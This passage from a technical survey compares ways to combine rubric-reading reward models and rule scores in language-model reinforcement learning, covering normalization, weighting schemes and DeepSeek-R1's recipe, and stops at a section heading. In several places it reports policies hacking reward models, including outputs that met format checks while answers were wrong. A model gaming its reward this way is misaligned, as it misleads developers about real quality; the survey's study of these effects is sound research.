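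*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rubrics are too long, since most have at least seven criteria. In its method, a large teacher model examines each response in a pair, quotes evidence for its strengths and faults, and turns the differences into a few criteria. A small model then learns to generate rubrics from 3,000 examples. An 8-billion-parameter judge using these generated rubrics, without further training, averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks. It averaged 79.0% when the teacher wrote the generator's training rubrics without this analysis, and 76.4% with no rubric.

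A bad rubric can mislead a judge model and make it less accurate than having no rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested a judge based on Qwen3-8B on 300 difficult comparisons. It chose correctly 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so the gain from good rubrics is partly a result of how they were chosen.

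C2 trains the judge to recognize such rubrics. To find examples, the researchers measured the margin by which an untrained judge favors the correct response:

$$m(c) = \log P(\text{correct}\mid c) - \log P(\text{wrong}\mid c)$$

They compared this margin, $m(c)$, with the margin without a rubric, $m_0$. A rubric counts as helpful if $m(c) > \max(0, m_0)$ and as misleading if $m(c) < \min(0, m_0)$. For example, if $m_0$ is 0.4, a rubric that raises the margin to 1.2 is helpful and one that lowers it to −0.5 is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.2 is neither, because the margin shrinks but the judge still chooses correctly.

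For each comparison, the researchers sampled 16 rubrics and kept the most helpful and the most misleading one. They trained the generator to prefer the helpful rubrics and the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing a response. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and judges again without a rubric.

As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tülu 3, a weaker base model, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good, perhaps because it rejected some useful ones.

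Criteria can also come from people's own comments. For Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, the starting point was written feedback from annotators on about 40,000 pairs of responses. A language model extracted short principles, such as "clarity", and noted whether each response met them. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators had mentioned something similar, which left 1,414 distinct principles. A 70-billion-parameter model then learned to say whether a response meets a given principle, and its reward is

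$$r(x,y,c) = \log P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c) - \log P(\text{No}\mid x,y,c)$$

A reward of 0 means that the model considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. Users can change the principle without retraining the model.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also let the user state the principle. They wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training, and had four strong language models rank responses by each one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the rankings on which the four models largely agreed. In a demonstration, they trained a policy on 2,000 prompts, using this model as the only source of reward and a single written principle about safe and considerate answers. After training, the policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered alternatives more often when it did refuse.

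### Predicting preferences and obeying criteria are different skills

Most benchmarks for reward models label one response in each pair as correct, either because people preferred it or because it is factually right. A model can score well on them by picking the generally better response, even if it ignores the criteria. To test whether it follows the criteria, researchers have to change the criteria while keeping the responses the same.

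PrincipleBench, a benchmark from Wang and colleagues, contains 487 pairs in which one response meets a named principle and the other doesn't. Their model chose correctly 91.6% of the time when given the principle, but a Bradley-Terry model that never saw the principle scored 89.5%. A response that fails on one principle is usually worse overall, so a model can score nearly as well by judging general quality instead of applying the principle.

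Yu and colleagues built a more demanding test, RABench, around the 50 principles they had left out of training. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 63.0% to 71.4% for three conventional reward models. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, so reading the principle helped.

Even so, a reward model can get many of RABench's rankings right through general taste. Ten language models wrote new responses meant to follow each principle, so the more capable models' responses may rank high under almost any principle. Language models also supplied the correct rankings, although the researchers kept only those that two human reviewers accepted.

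A stricter benchmark would have the reward model compare the same two responses under opposing principles, such as "be brief" and "be thorough". A model that ignored the principle would choose the same response both times and score exactly 50%, even if it were good at judging overall quality.

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues comes close to this. They took 398 pairs of responses from RewardBench and made two edited versions of each rubric. One version reworded a criterion without changing its meaning. The other changed the criterion to favor a particular response. In the Superman example, "be concise" became a demand for enriching detail. Another language model proposed the edits, and a separate call to the same model checked them without seeing the correct answers or the judge's choices.

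Changing the criterion's meaning shifted the judge toward the targeted response by an average of 4.58 in log-odds, while rewording it had a much smaller effect. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so a shift of 4.58 multiplies the odds by about 98. A judge that was evenly split would become 99% confident in the targeted response. But a judge that gave it a 0.25% chance would now give it about 20% and still choose the other response, so we can't tell from the average shift alone how often the verdict changed.

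The judge in this experiment, LatentGRM, reasons in a short sequence of numerical vectors instead of written text. When the researchers also gave it the original rubric together with the vectors it had produced under the changed rubric, its preference still shifted by 2.75, so the changed criterion had affected the evaluation itself and not only the final step.

This is good evidence that a rubric-conditioned judge can respond to what a criterion means. But it comes from only one judge, and the researchers kept only edits where both calls agreed on which response would benefit. Subtler changes may have less effect.

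### Comparison with models that don't read criteria

On ordinary preference benchmarks, reading criteria helps most when style and substance point in different directions.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF and a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses | RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| The same two models | JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 |
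| C2 and a reasoning judge trained on the same preferences (both Qwen3-8B) | RM-Bench | 81.3 | 87.8 |
| The same two models | JudgeBench | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| CDRRM with 8 billion parameters and INF-ORM, an older conventional model with 70 billion | RM-Bench | 70.9 | 85.8 |
| The same two models | RewardBench | 95.1 | 92.0 |

RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of correct and incorrect responses, and its hard subset pairs a plain correct response with a more polished incorrect one. On that subset, RLBFF scored 80.5% and the Bradley-Terry model 64.2%. On the easy subset, where the correct response is the more polished one, the Bradley-Terry model scored higher, 89.2% to 85.5%. Much of the benefit apparently comes from telling the model to ignore style.

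That instruction can also give the conditioned model an unfair advantage. Wang and colleagues gave their model the principle that best described each benchmark category, which revealed what that category tested. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, their model's lead over the Bradley-Terry model shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 points on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness.

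The C2 comparison is cleaner in this respect, because C2 writes its own rubrics and both judges reason before choosing. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much computation per judgment, but it still scored higher on RewardBench when the other judge could use the same amount by voting. Policies trained with DPO on C2's preferences also did better on AlpacaEval 2. Tülu 3 had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.0% with C2's preferences and 19.0% with the other judge's, while Qwen3-8B had 40.9% with C2's and 38.2% with the other judge's.

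Wang and colleagues report a larger gain in policy training. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with a principle-following reward model and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. The principle-following model in this experiment also reasoned at length before each judgment, so the principles may account for only part of the difference.

### Can developers trust the merged judgment?

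A reward model that receives criteria may still judge by its general preferences. Training rewards the correct verdict, however the model reaches it, so the model gains little from using the rubric when its general preferences already predict the verdict. When Liu and colleagues removed some criteria and their explanations from a judge's training data, the judge's accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points from 95.65%. They conclude that many criteria were redundant, but a judge that largely ignored its rubrics would produce the same result.

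The experiments with poor rubrics and edited criteria show that judges don't ignore rubrics completely. It is less clear what they do when a criterion contradicts a strong learned preference. Training on pairs where the better response depends on the criteria should help, because the judge could no longer predict the verdict from its learned preferences alone.

C2's safeguard could make this problem worse. It treats a rubric as misleading when the rubric leads the judge away from the recorded preference. If a developer wants very short answers but most annotators preferred detailed ones, the judge might reject a rubric that favors short answers, even though the developer's goal is legitimate.

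A system that writes its own rubric may also pick criteria that only justify the choice it was already inclined to make. The risk is greatest in CDRRM and C2, whose generators see both responses before writing the rubric. In one CDRRM example, the user asked for an executive summary of a website. The generator wrote that the answer must not stop mid-sentence or use unrequested headings and bullet points, which were exactly the faults of the losing response. Checking that a rubric leads to the correct verdict doesn't solve this, because a rubric written to justify that verdict will pass.

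In this approach's favor, a generator that has seen the responses can detect faults that nobody would think to list in advance, such as the unfinished sentence. For choosing between two responses, detecting such faults may matter more than independence. In policy training, though, a rubric written for each pair could hold responses to the same prompt to different standards. Rubric-ARM avoids this by writing the rubric from the prompt alone, but it can miss unexpected faults.

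The third concern is that developers have less direct control over how much each rule counts. If a policy trained with an additive reward becomes too cautious, the developer can lower the weight on the safety rules, but a rubric-conditioned model has no such weight to adjust. Developers can state priorities in words, for example by marking some criteria as hard rules, and Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better. But developers can't be sure that the model gives a criterion labeled "most important" the weight they intended.

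Written judgments help only in part, because they show which criteria the model marked as met but not how much each one counted. LatentGRM reasons in vectors instead of text. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn these vectors back into text, and it recovered every criterion's verdict in 94% of fully labeled test cases. But the vectors in that test encoded evaluations that another model had written, so the method may not explain LatentGRM's own judgments as well.

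Developers can still estimate each criterion's influence by changing one criterion at a time across many pairs and recording how far the model's preference moves, as in the test with 398 pairs. The estimate may not hold for the new kinds of responses that a policy produces during training.

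## How are the balancing weights set?

Developers who add a rule score to a reward model's score must choose a balancing weight, $\lambda$. In the sum $R_{\text{rm}} + \lambda R_{\text{rule}}$, one point of rule score counts as much as $\lambda$ points of reward model score. OpenAI fitted its weights to ranked examples, while constrained training adjusts a multiplier until violations fall to a chosen rate. Other methods include trial and error and changing the weights at every training step.

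### What a weight does to the policy

The drift penalty makes it possible to work out what $\lambda$ does. Written out for one prompt, the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Define a new distribution $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into $J$ leaves

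$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. For a hybrid reward, that means

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \lambda R_{\text{rule}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Raising a response's rule score by one point multiplies its odds against any other response by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.7 for a weight of $\lambda = 1$ and 7.4 for $\lambda = 2$.

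A weight therefore determines how much the odds of following a rule change, not how often the model ends up following it. Suppose a rule is worth one point, $\beta$ is 1, and the reward model scores all responses alike. If the starting model follows the rule 90% of the time, a weight of 1 raises this to 96% and a weight of 2 to 98.5%. If it follows the rule only 10% of the time, the same weights raise this to 23% and 45%. To choose a sensible weight, a developer needs to know how often the starting model follows the rule.

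The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Group normalization also rescales the rewards for each prompt, so the effect of a weight is harder to predict.

### Why the scales matter

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt. The reward model's scores run from 1 to 9, while the rule score is 1 if a response follows the rule and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Reward model | Rule | Sum of raw scores | Sum after normalizing each score |
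|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | **9** | 0.37 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 | **1.34** |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.66 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.37 |

A wins in the raw sum even though it breaks the rule, because the reward model's scores are much more spread out. The last column applies group normalization to each score before adding, and B wins.

Normalization still weights the scores in this example, but it sets the weight for each group from the spread of that group's scores. The standard deviations are 2.92 and 0.5, so dividing by them gives the same ranking as adding the raw scores with $\lambda = 5.8$. Any weight above 3 would have put B first.

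Normalizing the scores is a value judgment, because it gives every score the same spread whether the rule concerns British spelling or instructions for making a weapon. It can also magnify meaningless differences. Suppose the reward model gives four responses 5.02, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.98, and only the first breaks the rule. After normalization, their sums are −0.47, 1.21, −0.06 and −0.69. The last response follows the rule but ranks below the one that breaks it, because of a 0.04 difference that is probably noise. Adding the raw scores would have ranked the rule-breaking response last.

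Rare outcomes are similarly amplified. If half of 16 responses break a rule, each violation gets a normalized score of −1, but if only one does, it gets −3.87. That may be appropriate for a real violation, but a grader's single mistake is amplified just as much. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that when an algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the minimum noise in training updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal.

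### Setting weights by hand

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, set the weights by hand for models that design floor plans for apartment buildings. Program checks gave scores between 0 and 1 for geometry and for function, such as whether spaces overlap and whether enough apartments meet a minimum size. A reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons by architects judged overall design. Its raw score dominated the checks, so the researchers limited it to a range from −1 to 1:

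$$\hat R_{\text{rm}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{rm}}}{\alpha}\right)$$

They then added the scores with fixed weights, choosing $\alpha = 3$. Values from 1 to 4 worked about equally well, while a value of 10 lowered the scores on the program checks.

A larger $\alpha$ hurt the checks even though it makes the reward model's contribution smaller, probably because it also keeps high scores further apart. With $\alpha = 3$, raw scores of 6 and 9 become 0.964 and 0.995, so the policy gains little by moving from 6 to 9. With $\alpha = 10$, they become 0.54 and 0.72, and the gain is about six times as large. The right value therefore depends on where the policy's scores lie, which can change during training.

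Another approach first corrects for differences in the rewards' scales, then sets priorities among them. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) measures each reward's standard deviation on about 5% of the training data and sets its weight to the inverse. It then doubles the weight of the reward for covering the right topics, a factor chosen by testing on development data. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, a reward isn't amplified on prompts where all the responses score nearly alike on it.

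A sweep trains the policy with several weights and keeps the best result. This takes a lot of compute, because trying five values for each of two weights requires 25 training runs, and it doesn't always find an improvement. *VeriGate* (2026) added a verifier's reward to the scores for each step of a math solution, with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Larger weights didn't consistently help, and accuracy fell on some benchmarks.

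Weights can also have unintended effects. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write formal descriptions of work processes, with rewards for syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. Tripling the weight on one of these rewards only partly steered a Qwen model and failed to steer a Llama model, whose outputs collapsed into a narrow set. The study suggests that training favored simpler outputs regardless of the weights.

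### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, turned separate normalization into a general training method. Their algorithm normalizes each reward within its group of responses, multiplies the results by weights and adds them:

$$A(y_j) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k(y_j) - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_k$ is one of the rewards, and the advantage $A$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. A final step normalizes the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

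GDPO addresses a loss of information in ordinary GRPO, which adds the rewards before computing advantages. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second response passes one check, and 0 and 2 if it passes both, but GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in either case. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the earlier examples.) GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the second response passes both checks, so training reinforces it more strongly.

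Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On math problems with a length limit, the smallest model improved on every benchmark, but larger models' accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

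Changing a weight may have little effect. In the same study, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, and they lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong responses barely changed until the weight reached 0.25. Keeping answers short was much easier than solving the problems, so the model still learned to do so at weights of 0.75 and 0.5.

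Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a difficult math competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased that share. A gate like this can make the effects of weights more predictable when one goal is much easier than the other.

These experiments used only program checks as rewards, so they did not test GDPO on a rule score combined with a reward model's score. GDPO may work less well with that combination because a reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. Normalization can therefore magnify small score differences between equally good responses, whereas a check that every response passes adds nothing to the advantage.

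*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a verifier combined with a process reward model, a learned model that scores the steps of a solution. When the process scores are close together, GDPO can give an incorrect solution a larger advantage than a correct one.

Giving the scores equal spread also doesn't correct for overlap between them, such as a shared bias toward length. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but when added to GDPO's final step, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor. This changes the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards. Whitening, which a later section covers, tries to remove the overlap.

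### Transforming scores so that weak points count more

A weighted sum treats a gain of one point the same way whether the response was poor or already excellent. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding so that improvements to weak responses count more. For each quality $i$, they choose a reference score for the prompt and compute

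$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

If the reward model fits the Bradley-Terry formula, $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it wins that comparison. If the reward is the logarithm of this probability and $\beta$ is 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of being good.

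Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. People would hardly notice the difference. Raw scores raise the second response's odds by a factor of 10, because the Bradley-Terry scores differ by 2.3, while transformed scores raise them by only 1%.

The transformation also discourages a response from making up for a weakness on one quality with a strength on another. Take two responses, each judged for helpfulness and harmlessness:

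| Response | Chance of being good on helpfulness | Chance of being good on harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Uneven | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The responses tie on raw scores, but the balanced response is ahead by a factor of 1.8 after the transformation, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product is the chance that a response is good on both only if the two judgments are independent for a given response, which Wang and colleagues assume.

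The sum has no explicit weights. The reference scores set the balance instead, because the value of an extra point of raw score depends on how far a response scores above or below the reference. At the reference, the sum rises at a rate of 0.5 per point of raw score. The rate is 0.88 two points below the reference and 0.12 two points above it. A lower reference for helpfulness therefore makes that goal easier to satisfy and shifts training toward harmlessness.

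To test this, the researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums, each using a different weight. The transformed sum did better at every amount of drift from the starting model, and its advantage grew when the policy drifted far. A larger reward model, not used to train the policy, evaluated the outputs. But it was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the training rewards' biases.

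A stock refusal can serve as the reference for harmlessness, but to set the reference for helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the distribution of scores. In a test on helpfulness alone, replacing these references with zero gave worse results than applying no transformation.

Both rewards in this experiment were learned, so applying the method to explicit rules is again an inference. The inference is fairly natural when a grader outputs the probability $p$ that a response follows a rule, since $\log p$ can replace the second term. The logarithm of Sparrow's product formula for choosing among finished responses has the same form. But $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so one confident mistake by the grader could outweigh the rest of the reward unless the developer sets a floor.

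### Giving less weight to rules with scattered ratings

A developer with many rules may want to trust some graders more than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, base each rule's weight on the entropy of its ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings spread across the possible values. A language model rated responses from about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules. The rules whose ratings were more scattered predicted people's choices less accurately, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy. Their method, called ENCORE, gives rule $k$ the weight

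$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z)$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that got rating $z$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly entropy matters. Suppose one rule's ratings spread evenly over five values, while another gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another. The entropies are 1.61 and 0.33, so with the default $\tau$ of 2, the second rule gets about 1.9 times the weight of the first.

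*ENCORE* (2026), a later version of the paper, compares several weightings of the same ten rules. It scores each weighting by how often the resulting reward identifies the better response on the safety tasks in RewardBench.

| Weights on the ten rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Predicted from the prompt | 86.0% |
| Based on entropy | 88.5% |

Nearly all the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the other four, the difference was at most 2 points. The researchers did not train a policy with the reward.

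Entropy is also an imperfect sign of reliability. A rule that gives every good response a 5 and every bad one a 1 has higher entropy than a rule that gives everything a 3, but only the first is useful. The paper's proof assumes that a high-entropy rule doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, so it doesn't show that high-entropy ratings are uninformative in general. The case for ENCORE depends on the correlation, which comes from ten rules and two related datasets.

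Extending the method to the weight between the rules and a reward model is harder still, because a reward model's score is continuous and its entropy depends on how finely the developer divides the scale. ENCORE is more plausible as a way to build the rule score, with another method setting $\lambda$.

### Predicting the weights from the prompt

Safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra, so a single set of weights may not suit every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts the weights from the prompt. ArmoRM first scores a response on 19 qualities, such as correctness, honesty and verbosity. A small network then takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum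 to 1. This network is trained on preference comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

The researchers found that most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any set of positive weights would have favored long answers. They corrected each score before applying the weights:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average relationship across the dataset, but the score can still rise with verbosity on particular kinds of prompt.

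ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. Most of the gain came from difficult conversations and reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted weights, because ArmoRM also learned from detailed ratings that the other model didn't use. In the cleaner comparison in the table above, predicted weights beat equal ones by only half a point.

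Neither experiment trained a policy or combined a separate rule score with a reward model. In such a hybrid, if annotators often overlooked a rule on some kind of prompt, the network that predicts the weights would learn to give that rule little weight there. This would bring back one of the problems that rules are meant to solve. A developer could prevent it by setting a minimum weight for important rules.

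### Changing the weights during training

A weight that suits the start of training may not suit the end. The simplest solution is a fixed schedule, such as raising $\lambda$ from zero to its full value over the first few hundred steps. For example, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a warm-up schedule to phase in a length penalty. Because such a schedule depends only on the step number, the weights change at the wrong time if the policy learns faster or slower than expected.

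Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, adjust the weights to what the policy has already learned. For each prompt, their method averages the sampled responses' scores on every criterion, counts the responses with the highest total rewards more, and divides by the maximum possible score. The result, $P_k$, is near 1 when the best responses already satisfy criterion $k$. Apart from a small constant, the new weights are

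$$w_k' \;\propto\; w_k\,(1 - P_k)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ by default. If two criteria start with equal weights, and the best responses average 90% on one and 40% on the other, the second now counts 36 times as much.

The researchers trained three models and tested each on six benchmarks. They tried the method with starting weights that were either equal or suggested by GPT-4o, and the better of the two versions beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 2.5 points. When the smallest model was trained on general prompts, 47% of responses did well on initially difficult criteria, compared with 39% for fixed weights. Responses were also about a fifth shorter.

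The method worked only when the weights kept changing. When Huang and colleagues calculated them once and froze them, the smallest model averaged 46.0 on four general benchmarks, about the same as with fixed equal weights. With continuous updates, it averaged 48.6.

A criterion's score may stay low despite training because the criterion is impossible to satisfy for a given prompt or because the grader misjudges it. The method then keeps giving it a large weight. The study tested only rubric criteria with a maximum score of 10. A reward model's score has no maximum, so a developer would have to define what counts as full marks before using this method to balance that score against rules.

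Other adaptive methods have similar difficulties. *SAW* (2026) bases the weights on each reward's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but adding 10 to every score in the four-response example would cut the coefficient from 0.58 to 0.19. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) normalizes each reward as GDPO does, then reduces the weight of those the policy has largely mastered. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) instead changes which parts of a response each reward affects, and can be combined with adaptive weights.

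Adaptive weights don't always work better than equal ones. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared equal weights with two earlier adaptive schemes for training a 4-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. One scheme gave more weight to the qualities with the lowest scores, and the other to those that had recently improved. The overall scores were 78.9 with equal weights and 78.7 and 78.9 with the adaptive schemes. In another of the paper's experiments, equal weights led to wrong answers that met the format and length requirements, and a new adaptive method made these less common.

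### Few comparisons under equal conditions

These results don't show which method is best, because the studies used different models, data and rewards. Few studies compare several ways of setting the balance in the same experiment. Among those that combine a verifier with a learned reward, Pronesti and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with three weighted sums, with GDPO, and with their own method, G3PO, which has no weight. G3PO ranks all correct solutions above all incorrect ones, uses the process reward model to order the solutions within each group, and converts the ranks to evenly spaced advantages from 2 to −2.

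| How the two rewards were combined | Average accuracy on seven math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Sum, verifier counts 20% | 36.0% |
| Sum, verifier counts 50% | 37.5% |
| Sum, verifier counts 80% | 39.5% |
| GDPO | 37.6% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

The choice of weight made a difference of 3.5 points, while normalizing the rewards separately was no better than adding them equally. Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's lead to the strict priority it gives to correctness. But they also point out that a weighted sum guarantees the same priority if the verifier counts for more than half and the process scores stay between 0 and 1. The sum with 80% on the verifier should therefore also have ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one, yet it scored 2.6 points lower than G3PO. G3PO's evenly spaced ranks may explain some of its lead, since no run applied ranks to a weighted sum. Chance may also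 explain some of it, because each figure comes from a single training run.

The experiment covers only math, and its learned reward evaluates reasoning steps instead of general quality. So the results offer little guidance on how to balance, for example, formatting rules against a reward model for helpful conversation.

### How to check a setting

Before training, developers can check the weight on the rules by counting how often the combined reward ranks held-out responses incorrectly, as OpenAI did. The test set needs polished responses that break the rules, to reveal a weight that is too low, and poor responses that follow them, to reveal one that is too high.

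The choice of accuracy measure matters too. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared five ways of combining criteria with equal weights. On one dataset with a 27-billion-parameter grader, the methods ordered 89% to 94% of pairs correctly but got the complete ranking right for only 17% to 42% of prompts. Methods with similar pairwise accuracy can therefore rank a whole group quite differently, and group normalization uses the whole group.

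Ranking accuracy can't show how a policy will respond to the reward, so the next step is to train with several weights and plot quality against compliance. A setting is clearly worse than another only if it does worse on both. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026), one version of a weighting method left 1.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model's math responses over the length limit, while another left 3.7% over but was more accurate. Which is better depends on how much the developer cares about length.

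A new method should be compared with a range of fixed weights, as in the study by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. If it beats a single fixed weight on quality but loses on compliance, a different fixed weight might have achieved the same result.

Developers also need to recheck the weights as the policy changes. Suppose compliance with a rule rises from 50% to 98%. The standard deviation of the rule score falls from 0.5 to 0.14, so with a fixed weight, the reward model accounts for more of the differences in reward between responses. The policy may also have found new ways to raise the reward model's score. Developers can sample new responses at intervals, have people or a separate grader judge them, and recompute the ranking errors.

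In one such check, Pronesti and colleagues trained a model on the sum of the verifier and process rewards for three times the usual number of steps. The average process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and responses became 2.4 times as long, but accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Giving the verifier strict priority, as G3PO does, limited the damage. The process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.6%, though responses still nearly doubled in length.

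## How do published training recipes combine the two?

Developers of large models have to train for math, code, safety and conversation together, and their technical reports describe three ways to handle the rewards. Some developers use one kind of reward for each prompt, some combine several scores for the same response, and some replace the reward model's single score with a judge that reads rubrics. Most recipes combine these methods.

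### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The Chinese developer DeepSeek was already dividing prompts between the two kinds of reward in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used rules and test cases to score math and code, and a reward model to score tasks such as creative writing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero on reasoning problems using only rule-based rewards. The rules gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to marking off the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek used no learned reward models at this stage because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale runs, and because retraining them takes more compute.

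R1 itself went through two stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek writes the reward for the second stage as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

This looks like an additive combination, but it describes a batch of mixed prompts, and no prompt gets both of the first two terms. A single response gets the following:

| Type of prompt | Main reward | Added to it |
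|---|---|---|
| Math, code or logic | Correctness check | Format and language rewards |
| General, from the helpfulness data | Helpfulness reward model | Format and language rewards |
| General, from the safety data | Safety reward model | Format and language rewards |

On general prompts, the reward is technically a hybrid, but its explicit criteria cover only the form of the response.

The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek introduced it because its models mixed English and Chinese. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. Math scores were about the same either way. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower coding scores to make the reasoning more readable.

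DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall to limit the bias toward long answers. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning.

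The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward rose while the policy's performance fell on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

Limiting training with the reward model to 400 steps partly serves the purpose of a balancing weight, since the policy has less time to learn to exploit the reward model's errors. DeepSeek explains the choice without comparing it to other step counts, so 400 may not be the best number.

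### Routing prompts to rewards, or to teachers

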